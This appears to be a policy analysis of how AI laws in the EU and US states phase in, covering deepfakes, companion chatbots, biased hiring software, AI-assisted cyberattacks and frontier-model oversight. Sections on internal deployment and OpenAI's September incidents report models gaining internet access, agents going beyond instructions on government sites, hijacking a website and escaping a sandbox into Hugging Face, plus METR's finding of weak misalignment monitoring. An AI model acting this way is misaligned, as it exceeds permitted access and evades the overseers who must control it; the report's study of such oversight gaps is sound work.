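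The new directive widens the right to claim and makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can make the same presumption if the product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. From August 2028, a patient could use a manufacturer's breach of the AI Act's data-quality rules to help show that a scanner was defective. If the scanner injures her in 2027, she can use a breach of medical device law but not of the AI Act's rules, because they won't yet apply.

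The directive, too, covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. It compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of biased software cannot claim compensation under it. The Commission had proposed a separate directive that would have made other claims over AI easier, including discrimination claims, but dropped it in 2025.

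### The Grok images

The intimate-image ban, unlike the other protections, became binding less than a year after a public scandal. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X released a feature that let users alter photos of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok, including by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

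The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes how CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly in eleven days and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which would mean about 3 million across all 4.6 million.

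CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images, roughly 0.5% of the total, showed children. This estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Even the lower figure would mean more than 1,500 such images a day. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

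An unknown share of the 3 million images would have been lawful even under the new EU ban, because CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH also didn't check whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

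Some relevant laws were already in force, but others had not fully taken effect. In May 2025, the US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. It gave platforms a year before they had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, so that duty began on 19 May 2026, four months too late for the people in Grok's pictures. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make sharing such fakes a crime. The EU's Digital Services Act, however, already required X to assess and reduce serious risks on its platform, and the Commission opened an investigation under it on 26 January.

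The quickest government response was to block the service, which Indonesia and Malaysia did first. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an entry in an automated database of AI incidents, records that governments lifted some bans after safety measures were introduced.

### What the EU ban covers

The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal did not include a ban on these images. The Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations, and it began to apply a little over eleven months after Grok's feature appeared.

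The ban is stricter for makers of AI systems than for those who use them (deployers). Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker of a poorly safeguarded image tool is in breach if the banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, even if the maker did not intend it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material. A design studio that uses a badly protected image generator for advertisements does not break the ban, though the generator's maker does.

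For adults, the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It excludes cartoons, as well as partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts, so many of the bikini edits that caused the outrage in January would fall outside it. For children, the ban follows the EU's existing definition of child sexual abuse material, which also centres on explicit conduct and sexual organs, so some of the sexualised pictures of children might fall outside it too.

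Private individuals are a larger omission. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so on a plain reading a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home does not break the ban, which works mainly by making the tools harder to get. The EU's criminal directive may not cover him either, because it deals with people who make such images and then share them publicly. National criminal law may cover him, and the Omnibus leaves it in place along with a victim's rights over her own image.

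Makers of image tools have had to comply without final guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban started and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The maximum fine is already €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Lawmakers delayed the rules for hiring software but not this ban, probably partly because the harm was visible. Anyone could see the Grok images, whose victims included Sweden's deputy prime minister and several famous singers, whereas the public doesn't see a biased CV score.

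### Companion chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him.

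These suits rely on older negligence and product liability law, which judges have to extend to cover conversations. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed. The judge accepted that product liability could cover the app's design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

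Parents have trouble getting evidence, much as Mobley did. In another case, involving Google's Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl, the complaint relies on a school's logs of her searches and includes Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them, according to Bot Mutiny. The family accuses Google of withholding the rest.

Legislators reacted faster to these deaths than to biased decisions. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a person at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.

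California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must now have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that none of the frontier laws gives the public. SB 243 also reverses the usual order of duties, because companies must already follow these safety rules but don't have to start reporting to the state on how often they refer users to crisis services until July 2027.

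These laws still leave gaps. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could rule out certain foreseeable harms. SB 243's protections for minors depend on the company knowing a user's age. The law also exempts some bots, such as those used only for customer service or productivity, and the claim against Google under SB 243 may depend on whether one of these exemptions applies.

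The EU has no special rule for companion chatbots. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but an authority would have to prove that a chatbot distorted a child's behaviour. Since August 2026 chatbots have had to make clear that they are machines. This may not help a lonely teenager who already knows that and is attached to the character anyway. Companion apps aren't on the high-risk list, so their makers won't have to meet Article 9's risk-management duties even in 2028. The gap is mainly in the Act's scope, so later phase-in dates won't close it.

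Older EU law gives some protection. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, partly because of the risk to children, and fined its maker €5 million in 2025. The Product Liability Directive will let families claim for a medically recognised psychological injury caused by a chatbot released after 9 December. General product safety law has required consumer products to be safe since December 2024, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers apps.

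### Where existing law covers least

Existing law protects people least from companion chatbots. In most places no authority has to approve one before children use it, no agreed safety test exists, and families depend on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Protection is next weakest for automated decisions. The law clearly forbids discrimination, but victims seldom have the evidence they need to enforce it. The table is ordered from the least legal protection to the most.

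| Hazard | AI-specific duty | Law that helps now | Main harm left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots and minors | EU: ban on exploiting children since 2025, notice since August 2026, no risk management planned. New York and California: safety protocols in force | Negligence and product liability; data protection in the EU | Emotional dependence, and children whose age the company doesn't know |
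| Unfair automated decisions | EU: December 2027 for most uses, 2030 for older public systems. Colorado: notices from January 2027 | Equality and data protection law; US civil rights law, now weaker for lending | Bias that no single applicant can see |
| Sexual images without consent | EU: ban since 2 December 2026 | Criminal law in many countries; platform rules; image and privacy rights | Private use at home, and sexualised pictures that reveal no intimate parts |
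| Medical devices and machinery | EU: 2 August 2028 | Device and machinery safety law, with inspection of many products; strict liability for injuries | Faults peculiar to AI, such as worse results for one group of patients |

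## Dangerous capabilities and loss of control during the gap

The AI Act's strictest rules for hiring software and medical devices do not apply until 2027 or 2028, but its rules for the gravest hazards began early. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable models on the EU market have had to assess and reduce the risk that those models help with cyberattacks or weapons, or escape human control. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In the United States, California requires large developers to describe how they handle similar risks. Later start dates therefore explain only a small part of the gaps in these laws. Most come from the laws' limited scope, and concern the time before a developer releases a model or after other people have copies of it.

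| Hazard | Binding duty now | Gap that a later date should close | Gap that no date will close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by people using AI agents | EU: makers of models with systemic risk must reduce the risk | Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Attack software built around a model; copies of downloaded models |
| Biological and chemical weapons | EU: the same duty. California: large developers describe their approach | New York starts in 2027; Illinois's framework and audit start in 2028 | No US state limits the risk |
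| Models used inside the developer | California: confidential summaries. EU: coverage uncertain | Illinois's audit starts in 2028 | Use by staff outside the EU; small developers |
| Open weights and small developers | EU: the duty above, for the largest models. California: short notices and incident reports | Almost none | Whatever people do with their copies; models below the thresholds |

### Cyberattacks by people using AI agents

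On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers take network-probing software built by security testers and connect it to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model reached through an illegal reseller. The combination works faster than a human attacker, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. In October, attackers reportedly used one of these tools to break into the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for model makers.

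Martin gives no count of the attacks, and the rise is very recent. When Martin (2026) wrote *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September, AI had already helped software makers find and fix flaws at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. Experts still hadn't seen a matching rise by 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC describes the new tools as noisy and easy to detect, so attacks that use them may be over-represented among those that victims notice.

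Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. AI is suspected in many of the breaches but has not been confirmed in each case. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported the same day.

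The AI laws apply to these attacks at only one point. If a gang downloads an open model, connects it to free attack software and steals patient records from a hospital in Lyon, it commits several ordinary crimes. The attack software isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Article 9 duties will never apply to its developers. If they released it under a free and open-source licence, the Act largely exempts it. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires the hospital to manage its security and to send an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident.

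Article 55 obliges the company that made the model to assess and reduce the risk of this kind of misuse if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train and the company placed it on the EU market. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks that its signatories must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. To prove a breach, the Commission would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, not just that an attack succeeded. It is unclear which models the attackers used in Britain or Japan, and therefore whether this duty covered them. Japan's own AI law, passed in 2025, relies on cooperation and has no penalties.

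The American state laws would have covered even less. They count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed its AI agents step by step, it could steal $2 billion and the theft would not meet that definition.

For now, this gap probably matters less than it first appears. The NCSC says attackers are exploiting old weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Ordinary cybersecurity law, which requires the hospital to secure its own systems, therefore covers much of the hazard. It will cover less if future models find weaknesses that no careful organisation could have known about. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* reports that some models have already found and exploited such flaws.

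### Biological and chemical weapons

For weapons, Europe and the American states impose different kinds of duty. Under Article 55, a company whose model could help an amateur make a nerve agent must reduce that danger, whatever its own policy says. To do this under the code of practice, a signatory sorts each risk into tiers, decides in advance which tiers are acceptable, and proceeds to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

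Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies define their own tiers and acceptance criteria, so a company could set itself a lenient limit. But the AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, and since August the Commission has been able to order changes or restrict the model's sale. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still meet the Article 55 duty and show in some other way that it complies.

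California only holds a large developer to the framework the developer wrote, and doesn't limit the help a model may give. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. A developer might therefore argue that a model which walks a novice through published methods adds no catastrophic risk, even though patient, personal help may be what the novice lacks. The definition sets its casualty threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it would usually exclude an attack that could harm 40 people.

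New York's law will require more detail from January, and from 2028 Illinois will have auditors check each developer's conduct, mainly against the developer's own framework. Illinois residents will then have more information about the risk than they do now, but neither state will set its own limit, so developers will still decide how much risk is acceptable.

Other laws cover people who make biological or chemical weapons much better than they cover AI developers whose products advise those people. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention oblige their members to outlaw such weapons, so using a chatbot to make one is already a crime almost everywhere. The chemical treaty has an organisation that inspects factories, but the biological treaty has no inspectors. Neither treaty imposes duties on AI developers.

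### Models at work inside the developer

Developers use their strongest models themselves, sometimes long before customers can. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment and argue that it can be riskier than a public release. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, because a model that refuses less is more useful for research. These versions may also be able to do things that customers' versions can't, such as read the company's private code or start training runs. Outsiders can't see them, so user complaints and independent tests can't reveal their faults. The effects spread beyond the company, because developers use current models to help design the next ones.

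The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, so it is unclear whether they cover the company's own use of a model. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering much of this use. A company that supplies an AI system for its "own use" puts it into service, and recital 97 treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. Employees nearly always use a model through a system with tools and permissions attached, so on this reading most models in use inside a company would count as placed on the market.

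The same recital weakens this reading by making an exception for a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this describes an unreleased model that plans its experiments. The AI Office could answer that the experiments lead directly to the next product. Even on the broader reading, the model must be used in the EU, so one used only by employees in San Francisco would be outside the Act until the company sold it in Europe.

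The Act still gives European officials some early information about new models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Signatories of the code have also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to report serious incidents at any stage. But the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that until then, officials mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

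California deals with internal use more explicitly, through three duties for large developers:

- The published framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers.
- The developer must review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.
- It must regularly report its assessments to the state, as the law firm O’Melveny explains, in a confidential summary.

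Each duty has a weak point. The law doesn't define extensive use, so the developer decides when experimental use has become everyday use. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. The summaries are normally due every three months, but the statute lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the state in writing.

Even an honest company's disclosures can go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model's abilities may be quite different, but the company would not have had to disclose anything if it judged each change to be minor. Its next summary would describe the model as it was on one day, and would also go out of date as the model kept changing.

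New York's law will add a register of large developers in January, so officials will know which companies to ask, but not which models each company is running. In Illinois, the annual audit will cover the section of the law on internal-use summaries, so from 2028 an outsider should be able to compare a summary with the company's records. This is a true timing gap, and one of the few cases in which protection against a grave hazard will get stronger with time.

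The choice of trigger also matters in federal proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, and its main penalty is a ban on deployment. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself could therefore ignore a request, and officials might never learn that the model existed.

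### What OpenAI had to report in September

In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and had resumed on 1 October. Around the time of the pause, it also disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching federal government websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI warned the agencies concerned, and the agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

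Based on what OpenAI has made public, no AI law in force seems to have required it to report either matter. California's law came closest, but it mostly covers actual harm, and there was none here. A harmless incident can be reportable if the model engaged in certain kinds of deception, but nothing public establishes that it did. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and their shorter deadlines won't apply to an incident that falls outside the definition.

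The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Signatories of the code have also agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, normally within five days. An incident in which a model gains some internet access but harms nobody doesn't obviously fit either category.

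The EU duty may have mattered more in other cases. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in May, but whether it covered this one depends on how much harm the hijacking did and whether the model was already on the market. Even if it did, the Commission could not have fined the company at that time. OpenAI did file a serious incident report after the break-in at Hugging Face, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one.

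A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. This makes some sense, because a small office that received hundreds of trivial reports might overlook a serious one. But when models escape control, incidents that cause no harm are warnings of ones that could. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

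The reporting duties also depend on a company noticing an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. In California, the 15 days run from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring has longer to report.

No American law required OpenAI to pause, to disclose that it had paused, or to convince anyone that it was safe to resume. The company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it made that judgement itself. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act could in principle support an order to reduce a risk, but only for models the Act covers, which may not include research models.

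OpenAI has since asked for stricter rules. In August it urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September it asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request may be partly self-interested, since OpenAI can afford such duties more easily than its smaller rivals can. It still weakens the argument that developers couldn't cope with duties beyond disclosure.

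### Why no date closes the gap for open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The EU's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the most capable ones, those with systemic risk, so their makers have to assess the dangers and reduce them before release. After release, the maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model, but the maker of an open one can't do any of this for copies that other people already have. The Commission could order the maker to stop distributing the model, but those copies would keep working.

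It is then hard to apply the law to anyone else. People can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing safeguards takes far less. So the original maker has lost control of the model, the person who made it dangerous isn't a provider, and a criminal who uses it won't comply with the AI Act. Applying the Act's duties earlier or later would not change this.

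A new rule could reach companies that host models for others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require these companies, along with developers and businesses that deploy AI, to secure the systems they control. This would help with the resellers and with criminals who rent computing power, but not with those who run a model on their own machines. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it also has a commercial reason to want more rules for firms that host open ones.

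The American laws create a different problem by making no special provision for open models. A large developer in California must publish its framework and a transparency report whether it sells access or gives the weights away. But the incident-reporting duty depends on the developer finding out what its model has done, which is much harder once other people are running it. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since many open models are already freely available and overseas companies developed many of them.

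Small developers fall outside the American rules in two ways, the first of which depends on revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue owes California only incident reports and a short notice at each release. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the state also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the fuller duties by putting its models in a subsidiary. But a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product has no revenue. It could train a model as dangerous as any on the market and use it in its own laboratory for years without owing the state any internal-use summaries.

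The second concerns computing power. The three state laws don't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), so a developer can't stay under the line by splitting the work. But better training methods can produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so models just below the line will grow more dangerous each year if the line doesn't move.

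The EU has a lower threshold and can adjust it more easily. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or reach justify it. In the states, the legislature would normally have to pass a new law. Lawmakers reasonably chose revenue as a measure of which companies can afford to comply, since audits and quarterly reports could bankrupt a small company that poses little danger. But revenue is a very poor indicator of how dangerous a model is.

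### How much voluntary safeguards cover

Where the law doesn't apply, people depend on developers' voluntary measures, some of which are substantial. Since its pause, OpenAI has run its frontier training without live internet access and has used its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These measures address the dangers of internal use far more directly than California's summaries do.

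OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI. No law in force requires a safety case for a training run.

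A second weakness is that a company can make promises that aren't legally binding. OpenAI wrote its May framework for regulators and kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which includes practices that go "beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). If only the newer document counts as the framework that California can enforce, the state may be unable to enforce the extra promises in the older one. Lawyers could dispute this, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the two documents as jointly setting out the company's practices.

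In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. American law let the company decide which safeguards such a release needed. In the EU, Article 55 required OpenAI to reduce the risk, and by then the Commission could enforce that duty.

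Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. Shared standards could be more stable than one company's promises, and OpenAI says it will build voluntary ones with other developers "with or without government support". It also says it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But companies could refuse to join the voluntary standards, or later leave, without penalty.

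The best outside evidence on whether such safeguards work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

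METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. It also saw evidence, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that could embarrass it and that no American law required.

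METR agreed that the risk was low because of limited ability, which is a poor basis for delay. Limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic and its rivals are working to build one, whereas good safeguards could go on protecting people as models improve. Illinois's auditors will start in 2028 and will check whether a company followed its framework. Nobody will have to answer the harder question METR considered, whether the risk is really low.

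## Whether the order follows the severity of harm

The EU put its rules for the most capable models ahead of those for chatbots, and its rules for hiring software after both. Whether this order follows severity depends on how the harms are ranked. People disagree about which harms are gravest, so it makes sense to begin with the lawmakers' own ranking.

### Ranking by each law's own scale

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act separated "unacceptable", "high-risk" and "limited risk" uses. The Parliament and the Council kept these tiers and added the chapter on general-purpose models, which grades them by capability. The table shows how many months after the Act entered into force in August 2024 each group's main duties start.

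| Group | Tier | Start under the 2024 timetable | Start now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Unacceptable | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Models with systemic risk | Graded by capability | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Chatbots and AI-made content | Limited | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | High | Month 24 | Month 40 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | High | Month 36 | Month 48 |

The timing of the bans and the model rules follows the severity of harm, but the timing of the high-risk rules does not. The high-risk rules start 16 months (Annex III) and 24 months (Annex I) after the rules for uses that the Act treats as less dangerous. The 2024 timetable had a milder version of this problem. The Annex III rules were due on the same day as the limited-risk rules, and only the Annex I product rules were due later, by a year.

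The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure and toys among the postponed areas, along with jobs, credit and policing. The maker of an AI safety component for a city's water supply therefore has no duty under the Act to test it until December 2027, while a company that publishes a deepfake of an actor must label it today.

The Act's fines give a different ranking. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, while the maximum for breaking either the transparency rules or the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3%. By that measure the two groups are equal and there is no inversion. The risk tiers are probably the better guide, because lawmakers used them to decide how much each group must do, and high-risk systems carry far more duties.

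Severity also varies within the tiers. Exam scoring, credit checks, border control and police face recognition all have the same start date under Annex III, although a wrongful arrest is usually worse than a wrong exam mark. Public bodies, such as the Dutch tax authority, caused some of the gravest recorded harm, and they may keep using older systems until August 2030. Lawmakers were still stricter with them than with private users, who have no deadline for older systems.

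This test is less informative for the other laws. The three American frontier laws cover only catastrophic risk, so they cannot put a milder hazard ahead of a more severe one. Only their duties can be compared, and Illinois starts its strongest duty, the outside audit, last. Colorado treats all the decisions it covers alike. South Korea started its labelling and risk-management duties on the same day, so it avoided the problem, though its promise to hold back fines covers both.

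### Ranking by what other law leaves uncovered

A late start date for an AI duty matters less if another law already prevents most of the harm. A faulty chest scanner is more likely to kill someone than a biased CV score, but scanners already face outside inspection and incident reporting. It is therefore fairer to rank hazards by the harm that remains under other laws. The judgements in the next table are rough and based on how existing law treats each hazard.

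| Hazard | Harm left after other law | Start of the main AI duty | Does the date fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and machinery | Small to moderate | August 2028 | Mostly |
| Hiring and credit scoring | Large, because victims lack evidence | December 2027 | No |
| Police searches with face recognition | Moderate to large | December 2027 | No |
| AI-made sexual images | Moderate | December 2026 | Yes |
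| Weapons and cyberattack help from the largest models | Large | August 2025 in the EU | Yes |
| Companion chatbots used by children | Large | None in the EU beyond a notice and a narrow ban | No date could fit |

This makes the Act's latest date, August 2028 for products, one of the easiest to defend. It doesn't help with hiring and credit, where discrimination law applies but the evidence needed to enforce it is missing.

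Lawmakers did not use this defence for the product dates. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the law's preamble, contains their reasons. In recital 40 they justified the later product date by noting that the original timetable also had a gap between the two groups and that companies need time to adapt. In recital 37 they wrote that the high-risk requirements address risks specific to AI and complement product law "without duplicating" it. If that is right, the delay leaves uncovered exactly the risks that product law misses, such as a scanner that works worse for one group of patients.

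Recital 9 is even harder to reconcile with the timetable. In it, lawmakers justified letting companies use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias by calling this work "a substantial public interest". But the same law gave makers of hiring software another sixteen months before they have to look for bias.

### The harm a delay lets through

A ranking shows whether the order is wrong but not how much the mistake costs. A simple formula can at least show what the cost depends on:

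**H = p × r × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)**

H is the harm that the duty would have prevented during a delay of T months. The monthly harm starts at r and doubles every d months, and p is the share of it that the duty would prevent. After t months, the monthly harm is r × 2^(t/d). Adding that up over the delay gives everything after p in the formula, and multiplying by p gives H. If the monthly harm stays constant, the formula reduces to p × r × T.

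The unit here is one month's harm at today's level, so r = 1. Suppose the duty would prevent 30% of the harm, the delay lasts sixteen months, as for Annex III, and the monthly harm doubles every eight months. The monthly harm then quadruples by the end of the delay and totals about 34.6 units, of which the duty would have prevented about 10.4. If the monthly harm stayed constant, the duty would have prevented 4.8 units.

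| How the harm changes | Let through in 16 months | Added by another 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 8 months | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Stays constant | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 7.9 | 13.1 |
| Doubles every 8 months | 10.4 | 25.3 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 26.0 | 193.9 |

All these inputs except the length of the delay are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many people biased software wrongly rejects in Europe each month, so r is unknown. No comparable duty has been in force long enough to show p, the share of the harm it prevents, though New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that p can be close to zero when enforcement is weak. The growth rate is also unknown, and the harm might shrink if companies improve their products without being required to.

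Harm also can't keep doubling forever. If half of all employers already screen applicants with software, that number can double only once. The larger figures in the table are therefore more plausible for a short delay, or for a hazard that is only starting to spread.

The formula is still useful for judging how precisely one needs to know the harm. The Commission initially estimated that its whole Omnibus proposal would save up to €433 million. On the inputs above, a delay would cost the public that much if the harm the Annex III duties address started at about €42 million a month and grew, or stayed constant at about €90 million a month. In a union of roughly 450 million people, the lower figure is about nine cents per person per month. Nobody knows whether the true harm is above or below that, and lawmakers postponed the duties without trying to find out. The comparison is skewed in favor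 of the delay, because the estimate included savings from other parts of the proposal. It also leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as a wrongful arrest.

The formula also leaves out harm that the legacy exemption allows after the duty starts. If harm is constant and exempt programs cause 40% of it after December 2027, the exemption would allow 0.12 units a month. By April 2031, it would have allowed as much harm as the delay did.

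For a disaster that may never happen, r is the monthly chance of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. This is much harder to estimate than the number of unfair rejections, and it depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

### How much can change in sixteen months

The EU and the states set their timetables in calendar months, but the pace of AI progress varies. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that a small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI ability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as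 between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

At that speed, the sixteen months by which the EU postponed the Annex III duties bring as much progress as about thirty months did at the earlier pace. The Act's entry into force and December 2027 are forty months apart, and if the faster pace lasts until then, that period will bring more than five years of progress at the earlier pace. Illinois's audit duty starts eighteen months after the governor signed the law, which is equivalent to nearly three years at the earlier pace. The first auditors may be checking a framework written for much weaker models.

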